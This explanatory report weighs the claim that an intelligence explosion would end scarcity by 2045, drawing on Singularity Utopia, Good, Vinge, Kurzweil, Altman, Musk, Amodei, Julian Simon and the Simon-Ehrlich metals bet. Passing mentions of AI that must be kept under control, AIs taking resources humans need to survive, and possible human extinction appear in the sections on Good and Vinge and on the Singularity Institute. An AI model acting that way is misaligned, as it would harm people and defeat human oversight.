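# Would an intelligence explosion end scarcity by 2045? The claim that intelligence is the ultimate resource

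## What the thesis claims and who has claimed it

The technological Singularity is the profound change that some writers expect once machines become more intelligent than people. They disagree about what would change, and only a few make an economic forecast. Those few argue that a shortage of intelligence causes every other shortage, whether of food, energy, housing or years of life, so runaway growth in machine intelligence would make all goods free by 2045 at the latest. Some heads of large technology companies now make similar but milder forecasts. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects money to lose its relevance. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s.

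### The strong version

The boldest statement of the thesis comes from Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote for a website called Singularity-2045 and posted on the subject from 2011 to 2015. "Scarce intelligence is the source of all scarcity," the blogger wrote in *Singularity Defined and Refined* (2013). The blogger argued that technology overcomes shortages and all technology comes from intelligence, so explosive intelligence is "an explosion of resources". On this account, people grow old, go hungry and lack spaceships because nobody is yet intelligent enough to supply what is missing. A later post, *AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk* (2014), gives a date: "Everything will be free by year 2045."

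Singularity Utopia gave two reasons why prices would fall to nothing. The first, in *Post Scarcity Awareness As An Antidote To Despair* (2011), was that AI combined with molecular nanotechnology (the assembly of products molecule by molecule) would use resources so efficiently that they would in effect be "unlimited i.e. free". The blogger expected computers to reach human intelligence around 2035 and AI to make food "almost out of thin air" around 2040. The second reason, in *Post-Scarcity about Google+* (2015), was new supply from space. The blogger cited an estimate that one asteroid, 241 Germania, would yield a profit of $95 trillion at 2012 prices. The same post gives the main historical evidence, that a mobile phone cost $3,900 in 1983 and a vastly better one cost $10 or less in 2014.

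That evidence supports a much weaker conclusion. A price that halves every two years never reaches zero, and the ten dollars for the phone still have to cover metal, energy and rent. The asteroid figure is also odd because it depends on prices that would hold only as long as such metals stayed rare.

Singularity Utopia also listed four markers by which anyone could tell that the Singularity had arrived:

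1. Regenerative medicine has made everyone immortal.
2. Everything is free for everyone, and nobody needs to work.
3. Governments and crime no longer exist.
4. Limitless intelligence has made all resources limitless.

All four markers describe the state of society rather than the ability of machines. If computers came to outthink all of humanity but people still paid rent, the Singularity would not have happened by these markers. The blogger's definition therefore makes it trivially true that the Singularity ends scarcity. The factual claim is the prediction that growing machine intelligence will bring the four markers about. Singularity Utopia was certain of that too, and thought that even narrow AI (systems that handle one kind of task but lack general human ability) would probably be enough to set off the explosion.

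Singularity Utopia chose 2045 because people have tended to predict futuristic breakthroughs too early, and a late year could serve as a date "of total certitude". The posts give no calculation for it. The blogger thought the Singularity might well come sooner, but declined to name an earlier deadline, to avoid an anticlimax. A post of May 2013, *Everything Free - No Jobs - Utopia 2045*, adds a reason for naming a year at all. NASA had promised space colonies in about 50 years on an undated page, so the colonies remained 50 years away for as long as the page stayed up. This is a fair complaint, and naming a year makes the thesis easier to test than most of its kind. The certitude is harder to defend, because a history of premature forecasts is a reason to be less sure of any date, including a late one. Adding a margin for error shows how long a forecaster is willing to wait, but doesn't establish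 when the event will occur.

### Scarcity, plenty and free goods

Economists use the word "scarcity" more broadly than most people do. They call a resource scarce if using it for one purpose means giving up another use of it. A field that grows wheat cannot also hold a housing estate, and a surgeon who spends the morning on one patient cannot spend it on another. A resource can be scarce even in a rich country, and even if it is cheap or free. Where a public hospital provides beds for free, for example, it rations them by waiting list instead of by price.

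For this reason "everything will be free" is a stronger promise than it sounds. Besides having no price, everything would have to be so plentiful that nobody needed a queue, a quota or an official to decide who gets it. The blogger Singularity Utopia recognized this and used air as the model. Nobody sells air at ground level, because nobody can withhold it and people who have enough of it do not want more. The blogger conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since people can suffocate and there is no air beyond the planet, but claimed that in a true post-scarcity world every good would be far more plentiful than air is now.

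This report distinguishes two claims. *Full post-scarcity* is the stronger claim that everything is free and no resource has to be rationed. *Plenty in basic goods* is the weaker claim that food, shelter, energy, health care and ordinary products become so cheap that nobody lacks them. It is compatible with money, wages, property and an auction for the flat with the best view. The blogger Singularity Utopia drew the same distinction in reply to some anti-capitalists who argued that post-scarcity had already arrived and that only profit-seeking held it back. Even unrestricted abundance at the level of 2012, the blogger wrote, would be "a good harvest within a scarcity-based world". The distinction matters because a cheaper product, such as a phone, counts towards plenty in basic goods but is very little evidence about whether rationing could ever stop.

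### Machines that design machines

The thesis's claim about intelligence is much older than its claim about prices. It goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

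Writers today use *intelligence explosion* in much the same sense as Good, to mean that AI improves AI in a loop, so that years of progress take months or less. Many set the starting point lower than he did, at *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least the full range of human cognitive work.

Good's argument is about machines designing machines. No step in it mentions goods, prices or wages. He had touched on economic effects a few years earlier, and the picture there is mixed. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected an "explosive development in science", with medicine advancing by giant strides every month. He also expected overpopulation, because disease would disappear, and unemployment, because the machines would design efficient robots. The machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate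 for the problems that their own existence had caused. Overpopulation is a shortage of room and provisions for the people alive, so Good had intelligence exploding and at least one old scarcity getting worse. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, attached the word Singularity to this idea. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken, in a colleague's paraphrase, of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though he seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, used the term for the point at which the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence means that "our old models must be discarded and a new reality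 rules". He named four routes to it: a computer that wakes up, a network that wakes up, a close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence, rather than riches, the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His essay comes closest to describing an age of plenty in the scenario where the Singularity fails to happen. Hardware becomes very powerful but superhuman intelligence never emerges, and people probably regard the result as a golden age that is also the end of progress. He listed human extinction among the possible results if the Singularity does happen.

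The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the magazine *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. People would combine their brainpower with that of their computers. He puts the date at 2045, when he says humans will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). He also forecasts very cheap energy and goods, but his definition does not depend on them.

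The blogger Singularity Utopia credited Kurzweil and Vinge as influences but accused both of not fully comprehending the Singularity. Their biggest mistake, in the blogger's view, was to think it unpredictable. The strong thesis depends on the Singularity being predictable, because anyone who thinks the world after it is beyond human understanding has no basis for promising that everything in that world will be free.

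Other people who took the intelligence explosion seriously expected resources to remain scarce, so believing in the explosion does not commit anyone to believing in free goods. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that wanted an intelligence explosion to have good consequences, saw a plausible danger that AIs may use the scarce resources humans need to survive. Singularity Utopia dismissed such worries on the ground that the resources of space are practically limitless. But Matt Frohlich, writing on a blog that also carried several of Singularity Utopia's posts, counted the inevitability of scarcity among the few principles one could expect to hold in a posthuman society.

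### Altman on intelligence and energy

Sam Altman's version of the thesis requires energy and good governance as well as intelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He writes that these two have long been the fundamental limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else".

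He is relying on the idea of a *bottleneck*, or weak link, which is an input or task that limits total output however plentiful the others become. A bakery with a thousand ovens and one sack of flour can bake only one sack's worth of bread. In these terms, Singularity Utopia's thesis is that intelligence is the only bottleneck that matters, since enough of it would clear all the rest. Altman names one physical and one mental bottleneck, then adds a political one, good governance, in brackets. It is not obvious that a data centre can produce good governance, and a reader who thinks it scarce could accept everything else in Altman's sentence and still doubt the conclusion.

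Altman's claim about cost is also more modest than the word "abundant" suggests. He expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity as data-centre construction is automated. By his figures, an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. This is tiny, but a person or machine that wanted a great deal of thinking would still have to pay for a great deal of power. Energy also comes up as a limit on the supply of computing itself in a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, whose notes list "why energy is the binding constraint to chip-building" among the topics.

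In Altman's account, robots would turn cheap intelligence into cheap goods. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the old way, and those robots would then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres. He says the Singularity happens "bit by bit", and he expects people to find new things to want as they grow richer. That expectation is hard to reconcile with full post-scarcity, because if wants grow along with output, people may always have to choose between some of them.

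### Musk on money

Musk has repeatedly made more striking claims. In 2024 he told the Viva Technology conference that "there would be no shortage of goods or services" and that a "universal high income" would support people who no longer had to work, though Fortune (2025) noted that he did not detail how this income would function. On 19 November 2025, at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, he guessed that money would "stop being relevant" at some point if AI and robotics kept improving. Gizmodo reported that at the same event he said work would become optional in 10 to 20 years, or between 2035 and 2045, but he gave no year for money becoming irrelevant.

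In the same answer, Musk acknowledged that "there will still be constraints on power, electricity and mass," according to *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* (Fox Business, 2025). He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as a picture of the good outcome. In these science fiction novels, AI provides plenty and people work only if they feel like it. According to Business Today, he has also said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, is the only way to end poverty and give everyone excellent medical care. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, though that does not make it wrong.

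Elon Musk's statements in 2026 grew bolder but no more exact. On a podcast in January, he told people not to save for a retirement 10 or 20 years away if "any of the things that we've said are true". He also warned of a "bumpy" path with social unrest, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Universal High Income'*. In April he proposed that the US government pay the universal high income by cheque. In July he told *The Economist* that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years. On 29 October he wrote that saving for the distant future is "pointless with the advent of super-intelligent abundance", a post that Mint (2026) reported alongside his earlier remarks. At an investment firm's annual conference, he said that a superintelligence could build anyone a castle "as a side project". IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*, found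 no timetable or explanation of how this would happen.

This falls further short of full post-scarcity than the headlines suggest, because of the exception for power and mass. If these remain limited, a tonne of steel or a gigawatt that goes into one person's castle is not available for someone else's, which is scarcity in the economists' sense. A computer could allocate them without using prices, so money might disappear, but they would still have to be rationed.

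The federal cheques also suggest that money would remain, because they are useful only to people who still have to buy things. Musk may mean the cheques for a period of transition and the end of money for later, but his argument that they would cause no inflation assumes an economy with prices. He argued in April that prices need not rise when AI and robots raise output by more than the money supply grows. NDTV, in *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*, reported that he expected output "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's.

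The textbook equation for this is M × V = P × Y. M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year the average dollar changes hands, P is the average price and Y is the quantity of goods and services. Suppose that Y grows a thousandfold, M doubles and V stays the same. P then falls to one five-hundredth of its old level, and a $500,000 house whose price fell in proportion would cost $1,000. Such a world would have many times the basic goods people need, but it would still have prices. Because P is an average, some things, such as land, could become more expensive while most became nearly free.

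### Three separate questions

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence on whether human-level AI will arrive before 2100, whether an explosion would follow, and whether the result would be disastrous or hugely beneficial. They treated these as separate claims, each needing its own support. The thesis about scarcity should be handled similarly, because people easily mistake evidence for one part of it for evidence for the whole.

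Good's subject was whether intelligence will explode. The answer depends on how AI research works, particularly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. An intelligence explosion could happen without changing the price of basic goods such as bread.

**Would an explosion make goods plentiful?** This depends on which other inputs to production are bottlenecks, how far intelligence can replace them, and who owns the output. The answer may also be different for basic goods than for full post-scarcity. Plenty doesn't strictly require an explosion. Singularity Utopia thought that even linear technological growth would probably be enough to make everything free.

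Musk and Altman could be right that scarcity will end, but it might end decades after 2045. An intelligence explosion might not come until 2060. Or it might come in 2035, but the mines, power stations and factories it requires might take until 2070 to build.

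## The argument from intelligence to every other resource

Singularity Utopia asserted that intelligence is the source of every other resource but never set the reasoning out in order. Pieced together from the posts, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology is a product of intelligence.
2. Technology creates resources. It finds uses for matter that was useless before, and it gets more out of each unit of what people already use.
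3. Machine intelligence can grow without limit.
4. Therefore every resource will become unlimited.

The first premise is close to a definition. The blogger wrote that technology "is essentially intelligence", which few people would dispute if it means that nobody can make a technology without knowing how. Taken literally, it is wrong, because a crane needs steel and diesel as well as a design. There is still good reason to single out knowledge among the things technology needs, because any number of people can use it at once. Every building site in the world can use the same formula for stronger concrete, but only one can use a given bag of cement. The blogger quoted the writer Ramez Naam, who calls innovation "the only resource that is expanded, not depleted, the more we use it".

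The second premise is an empirical claim with considerable historical support. The third is also empirical, but nobody could have evidence for "without limit". Even Kurzweil forecasts a finite expansion of human intelligence, a millionfold by 2045, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book. The argument doesn't need "without limit", though. If more intelligence leads to more resources at all, machines far more intelligent than people might be enough to make basic goods plentiful.

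The argument skips a step between the third premise and the conclusion. It needs another premise, which the blogger took for granted, that either intelligence is the only thing limiting the supply of any resource or enough intelligence can always replace whatever else limits it.

### Simon's case for ingenuity

The economist Julian Simon made the best-known case for the second premise in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, revised in the 1990s), where he argued against forecasts that a growing population would exhaust the world's minerals, food and energy. He measured scarcity by price instead of by tonnes in the ground, because people want a material for what it does. They want copper to carry electricity, for example, so anyone who finds another material that carries it as well has in effect added to the supply of copper.

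In Simon's mechanism, growth in population and incomes creates a shortage of some material, which raises its price and makes it worthwhile to look for new deposits, better extraction methods and substitutes. Most searchers fail, he wrote in APS's *Resources and Population*, but a few succeed, and their discoveries leave people better off than if the shortage had never happened. One of his examples is the sixteenth-century English iron industry, which was running short of wood for charcoal. Smelters already knew about coal, but its impurities spoiled the iron. The wood shortage gave them a reason to solve that problem, and coal smelting became a foundation of the Industrial Revolution.

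In the chapter *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, Simon concluded that natural resources "are not finite in any meaningful economic sense". In another chapter, *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, he named knowledge as the major constraint on enjoying unlimited raw materials "at acceptable prices". He bet his own money that metal prices would fall.

Simon's argument seems to transfer easily to AI. He welcomed population growth because more people meant more minds to solve problems, and a data centre might supply those minds without more people to feed. He also thought that human beings were the one important resource becoming scarcer, since wages were rising all over the world. Machines that could do people's work would ease that shortage too.

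But Simon's "unlimited" refers to the entire future. In the short run, he wrote, all resources are limited, including the number of pages his publisher would allow him. A resource that never runs out can still be supplied too slowly to meet demand. When critics cited the second law of thermodynamics, Simon replied in *The Grand Theory* that the law applies to closed systems, whereas energy and matter keep arriving on Earth from space. That is a fair answer to the fear of running out, but it does not settle how much anyone can have this year, and full post-scarcity requires enough for everyone at every moment. In the Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite*, he compared resources with the points in a one-inch line, which nobody can count. The line's length is still limited, however, so the comparison works against the strong thesis.

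His mechanism also depends on shortages. Inventors can see from the rising price where to look, and they earn money if they find something. If everything were free, somebody would need another way to decide which problems the machines should work on.

### Kurzweil's chain from energy to medicine

Simon explained why resources had become more plentiful in the past. In a June 2024 article for *The Economist*, Ray Kurzweil described how AI might speed up the process. Deric Bownds, who reposted the text on his blog, called it a fun read but said he had too many reservations about its details to begin listing them.

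The argument starts with materials. Solar cells have become 99.7 per cent cheaper per watt since 1975, but Kurzweil accepts that they are still too expensive and inefficient to replace coal and gas completely, and that batteries are not yet cheap enough to cover nights and winters. AI can sift through billions of chemical combinations in simulation, and he credits Google's GNoME system with finding hundreds of thousands of new stable compounds. Once AGI has found the best materials, he expects solar energy to become "so abundant as to be almost free".

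Cheap energy then lowers the cost of manufacturing. Robots take over the labour, including mining, and AI finds common elements that can replace rare ones. Kurzweil concludes that most kinds of goods will become "amazingly cheap and abundant". Better manufacturing also makes computing cheap enough to simulate the human body, beginning with proteins, then cells, organs and finally the whole body. He expects simulated trials to replace clinical trials and doctors to fit medicines to each patient. He forecasts that between 2029 and 2035, medical progress will begin adding a year to life expectancy every year for people who look after their health.

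Each step is plausible as a general trend, but the argument repeatedly skips from finding something to having it. A computer may identify a better solar material overnight, but the "photovoltaic megaprojects" that follow need factories, land and power lines. Kurzweil himself concedes this for medicine, where much more laboratory research has to come first because the simulations need accurate data. The speed of processes in living cells limits how fast that research can go.

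In the summary of his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that data will soon make up "100 percent of the value of all products and services", which will drive down the cost of everything. But a product can still be expensive when data makes up all of its value. Simon mentions a floppy disk that contained a cent's worth of petroleum and sand but sold for $450 because of the information on it, a word-processing program.

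### The price of a house

Kurzweil says that the cost of almost all goods comes largely from energy, labour and raw materials. In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, the writer Tomas Pueyo adds land to a similar list. He traces a truck, for instance, back through its parts to ore, oil, energy and labour. A new house is a good test of both lists, because everyone needs shelter and builders record their costs.

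*Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports a survey of American builders by their trade association. The average new single-family house sold for $665,298 (Pennsylvania Association of Realtors, *How Much Did Home Construction Cost in 2024?*), and *How much did it cost to build a new home in 2024?* (Chicago Agent Magazine) itemizes that price.

| Part of the price | Amount | Share | What better ideas could do |
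|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (labour, materials, energy) | $428,215 | 64.4% | Replace labour with robots, use less material, find cheaper substitutes |
| Finished lot | $91,057 | 13.7% | Lower the cost of preparing the site, but not add land in the same place |
| Builder's profit | $72,971 | 11.0% | Lower it indirectly, if cheap construction brings in more competitors |
| Overhead, financing, marketing and sales commissions | $73,096 | 11.0% | Automate much of the office work and shorten the building time |

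In these accounts, construction combines labour, materials and energy, and ideas can reduce spending on all three. A machine could frame the walls and lay the pipes, and Kurzweil expects 3D printers to make whole houses. A better design might need half the timber. Cheap solar power would lower the cost of firing bricks and making cement. But cheap energy alone would probably save less than its place at the start of Kurzweil's chain suggests. By Simon's figures, minerals and energy together accounted for only 1.6 per cent of US national product in 1988. Most of the saving would have to come from replacing human work.

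Replacing human labour takes more than intelligence, although Pueyo thinks intelligence is enough because "human work is just intelligence". A robot that replaces a bricklayer also needs a body, which is a machine, and Pueyo has already traced machines back to energy, raw materials, land and work. Robots make labour cheaper by using more of the other inputs.

Land is harder to make abundant through intelligence. Ideas can make more of it usable, as air conditioning did in the American South, and Pueyo looks forward to vertical farms and eventually to other planets, but ideas can't add a second plot to the same street. The table doesn't list permissions separately, but a plot with permission to build is worth more than the same field without it, and a builder pays interest while waiting for approval. Pueyo calls building law an "artificial" form of scarcity. It may be, but greater intelligence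 doesn't give an architect the authority to grant a permit.

A little arithmetic shows how much the parts that ideas cannot reach matter. Suppose that a share *s* of the price stays as it is while everything else becomes *k* times cheaper. The new price, as a fraction of the old one, is

*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*

If the whole lot price stays the same, *s* is 0.137. Making everything else ten times cheaper cuts the price of the house to about 22 per cent of what it was, or roughly $148,500, of which the lot is 61 per cent. If everything else became free, the house would still cost $91,057, so no advance in construction could make it more than about seven times cheaper.

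Treating the lot's price as fixed is a simplification. Robots could lower it by laying the roads and drains that turn a field into a finished lot, but buyers who saved money on the building might bid more for a good location. Although a house at a fifth of today's price would not be free, it would be a huge gain for anyone who needs one.

The claim that basic goods will become plentiful is easier to defend for food than for houses in places where people want to live. A pound of flour cost 56.5 cents in American shops in 2024, of which the wheat accounted for 10.5 cents, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The remaining 46 cents went on costs such as milling, packaging, transport and retailing, which are mostly labour, machinery and energy. If those became ten times cheaper and the price of the wheat did not change, the flour would cost about 15 cents.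 The price of bread should have room to fall even further in percentage terms, because farmers typically receive a smaller share of the price of more processed foods (Sweitzer, 2023, *Farmers' share of retail prices typically is smaller for more processed products*).

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

The calculation for the house separates the parts of a price that respond to better ideas from those that don't. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks much the same question about progress in general. He borrows the economic idea of a marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input while the others stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as one of these inputs and asking how much, and how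 soon, being smarter helps with a given task.

He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then lists five things that would still limit it.

The first limit on what intelligence can achieve is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to divide, and many experiments can't begin until the previous one has produced a result. The second is a need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better without a bigger accelerator. The third is that some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The last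 is physical law, which rules out travel faster than light and sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

Amodei thinks some of these limits can change. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. AI could help build the bigger accelerator, or make clinical trials cheaper or less necessary. He expects severe bottlenecks to limit what intelligence can do at first, and intelligence to find ways around more of them over time, though they may never disappear entirely and physical laws will not change.

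Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress, and the same few researchers often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

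He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. The formula for the house also applies to time. If a project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results, thinking ten times faster cuts it from ten years to 2.8, and thinking a thousand times faster still leaves just over two.

Amodei himself says these are guesses, and his company sells the technology. They are useful mainly because they show that someone can take bottlenecks seriously and still expect enormous change. His list of possible results includes the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years. Kurzweil's medical forecast is about as ambitious, but he expects simulation to replace trials, while Amodei expects trials to become faster and fewer.

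### Necessary, but is it sufficient?

Singularity Utopia's examples of hunger, short lives and missing spaceships show at most that intelligence is necessary for ending these shortages. Fire needs oxygen, but even a room full of oxygen does not ignite by itself. To conclude that explosive intelligence would end the shortages, the blogger would have to show that intelligence is also sufficient.

Applying the same argument to energy shows the gap. Every technology uses energy, and a shortage of energy holds back all other production, so by this reasoning scarce energy must be the source of all scarcity. Simon comes close to saying so in *When Will We Run Out of Oil?*, where he calls energy "the master resource" and claims that with enough of it people can create all the others. If this kind of argument worked, a shortage of intelligence and a shortage of energy would each be the only obstacle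 to abundance, which is impossible.

Simon did not think minds were sufficient either. He compared North with South Korea and East with West Germany. By his account, each pair began with the same history, culture and demographic rates but ended up far apart in wealth. He attributed the difference to economic liberty and respect for property, and thought that a country's political and economic organisation influenced its progress most. East Germans were poorer than West Germans even though they had much the same science to draw on.

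A defender could answer that intelligence produces good institutions too, so smarter machines would find better ones. But Simon observed that the fundamental ideas about how markets and law create wealth have been available since David Hume and Adam Smith. He blamed their slow uptake partly on people's failure to understand them, which partly supports the defender. Ignorance isn't the only obstacle, however, since a homeowner who votes against new houses next door may understand how the vote harms other people.

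The better reply is that people have declared limits before and inventors have moved them. The economist W. Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that English industry would soon stall for lack of coal, and he saw no chance that oil would help. In 1914 the US Bureau of Mines put all future American oil production at 5.7 billion barrels, about ten years' supply. Simon collected such forecasts. Critics compared his optimism with that of a man enjoying his fall from the Eiffel Tower. Simon replied that the man knows in advance that the ground is there, while nobody has persuasive evidence of a comparable limit on energy.

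The commentary *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, on the web forum LessWrong, makes a similar point against Amodei. It questions how anyone could become confident that most of his bottlenecks cannot be bypassed.

This record should make anyone wary of calling a shortage permanent, but it covers a narrow range of cases. Jevons and the Bureau of Mines were wrong about the supply of a single material, when there were undiscovered deposits or a substitute was possible. We can infer little from their errors about how long a clinical trial must last or whether a town will allow a power station. Physicists do know some limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computing. Simon himself warned that the failure of past gloomy forecasts does not prove the next one wrong.

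Inventions can also work without ending a shortage. Simon believed that nuclear fission could already supply the world's energy at constant or falling cost forever. Amodei says nuclear power works well but has achieved much less than it could have because of regulation and misplaced fear. Replacing one energy source with another has also been slow. By Simon's count, people burned coal for about 300 years before they developed oil, and oil for about 70 before they invented nuclear fission. The intervals are shrinking, but 2045 is less than 20 years away.

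The LessWrong post is right that nobody can rule out a way around most individual bottlenecks. But the strong thesis requires a way around all of them by a fixed date, because if even one input stays scarce, everything that requires it will still have a price or a queue.

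## What two centuries of prices show about ideas and scarcity

If Simon was right that shortages lead to inventions, raw materials should not become more expensive in the long run, however many people use them. In 1980 he offered to bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that they would not. Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had warned that a growing population would need more resources than the planet could supply. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

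### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, at September 1980 prices. If the basket cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less they would pay him. Simon had originally proposed a stake of $10,000. The contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it fell due.

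Over the decade the world's population grew from 4.4 to 5.3 billion. The price of the basket of metals went from $1,000 to $1,003.93 before adjusting for inflation, according to Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute. Prices in general had risen by more than 57 per cent, so the basket would have had to cost about $1,580 to keep up. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07. The real price of the metals had fallen by 36 per cent, not 58 per cent, because the cheque was in 1990 dollars and has to be compared with $1,580 rather than the original $1,000.

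The prices of the five metals in the Simon-Ehrlich bet fell unevenly. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie shows that the real prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent and that of copper by about 20 per cent, while nickel and chromium ended only slightly cheaper. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than at the start.

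One good feature of the bet is that Simon's opponent picked the metals, so Simon could not choose ones that suited him. But nobody chose the decade carefully. The late 1970s were a cyclical peak for commodity prices, as *The Economist* pointed out in a passage quoted by Weeks Population (2011), and prices that start from a peak are likely to fall whether or not anyone invents anything. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold metals he did not own and gained when they became cheaper. A short sale can make money for many reasons other than the seller being right about the future of civilisation.

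### Other decades, other winners

Several economists have therefore rerun the bet with other dates. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) simulated a bet starting in every year from 1900, with equal amounts of money in the same five metals, and tracked the inflation-adjusted price of each basket over 10 and 25 years. Ehrlich won most of these bets. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

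Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who admire Simon and wrote *Superabundance* (2022), repeated the exercise in Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*. They divided the metals' prices by workers' hourly pay instead of adjusting them for inflation, and Simon came out slightly ahead.

| Rerun | How it measures price | Number of bets | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 10 years | Adjusted for inflation | 99 | 38.4% |
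| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | Adjusted for inflation | 84 | 40.5% |
| Human Progress, 10 years | Hours of work | 110 | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, 10 years, no war years | Hours of work | 73 | 69.9% |

The last row applies the war clause, and Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war. That probably removes many of the bets that ended during the commodity boom of the 2000s, which were among the best for Ehrlich. The bets in the other rows overlap. A bet from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1981 to 1991, so 99 bets contain only about ten separate decades of evidence, and winning six of those ten would be a narrow victory for either man.

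Ritchie also ran the bet decade by decade for each metal and found that Simon and Ehrlich would have split the wins about evenly. The long-run level of prices is more informative. Over more than a century, the inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals fluctuated widely but ended close to where they began, while the world's yearly output of copper grew 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold. This counts against Ehrlich's theory, because demand on that scale should have made the metals much more expensive if they were running out.

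Copper's price history is less encouraging for the strong thesis about intelligence. Geologists, chemists and engineers learned a great deal between 1900 and 2020, yet copper cost about as much relative to other goods at the end of that period as at the beginning. Their ideas only offset rising demand and the exhaustion of old mines.

### Prices in hours of work

Pooley and Tupy got a different result from nearly the same data because they used *time prices*. A time price is the money price of a good divided by the hourly wage, which gives the hours a buyer must work to afford it. If a sack of rice costs $20 and the buyer earns $10 an hour, its time price is two hours. If the price and the wage both double, the time price stays the same, so it needs no correction for inflation.

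Between 1900 and 2019, the money price of the five metals rose by 2,909 per cent, or multiplied by about 30, while the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers multiplied by about 236. A worker in 2019 could therefore buy the basket with about an eighth of the labour it took in 1900. The metals kept their price relative to other goods, but hourly pay rose much faster than prices.

Tupy and Pooley apply the method to 50 commodities, from oranges to coconut oil, in Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026). The time prices of all 50 fell between 1980 and 2025, by an average of 70.9 per cent, so goods that took an hour to earn now take about 18 minutes. Starting in 1980 favours this result, for the same reason that the year was lucky for Simon, but the choice seems to affect the size of the fall more than its direction. In *“Superabundance” Review* (2022), on the blog Economist Writing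 Every Day, the economist Jeremy Horpedahl reports that commodities in general also became cheaper if the series starts in 1850, 1900 or 1960, although crude oil and gold were exceptions from 1960 to 2018.

The headline figure of the index is harder to defend. Tupy and Pooley multiply the gain per person, 3.44, by the growth in population, 1.85, and conclude that resources became 6.36 times as abundant. If the population doubled while every time price stayed the same, the index would double, although nobody could afford more than before. *Is the Simon abundance index any good?*, a reply to a reader's question written by a doctoral student at Iowa State University, makes a similar objection. The 2026 report mistakenly describes the world as more than six times better supplied "per capita", although its own figure per person is 3.44.

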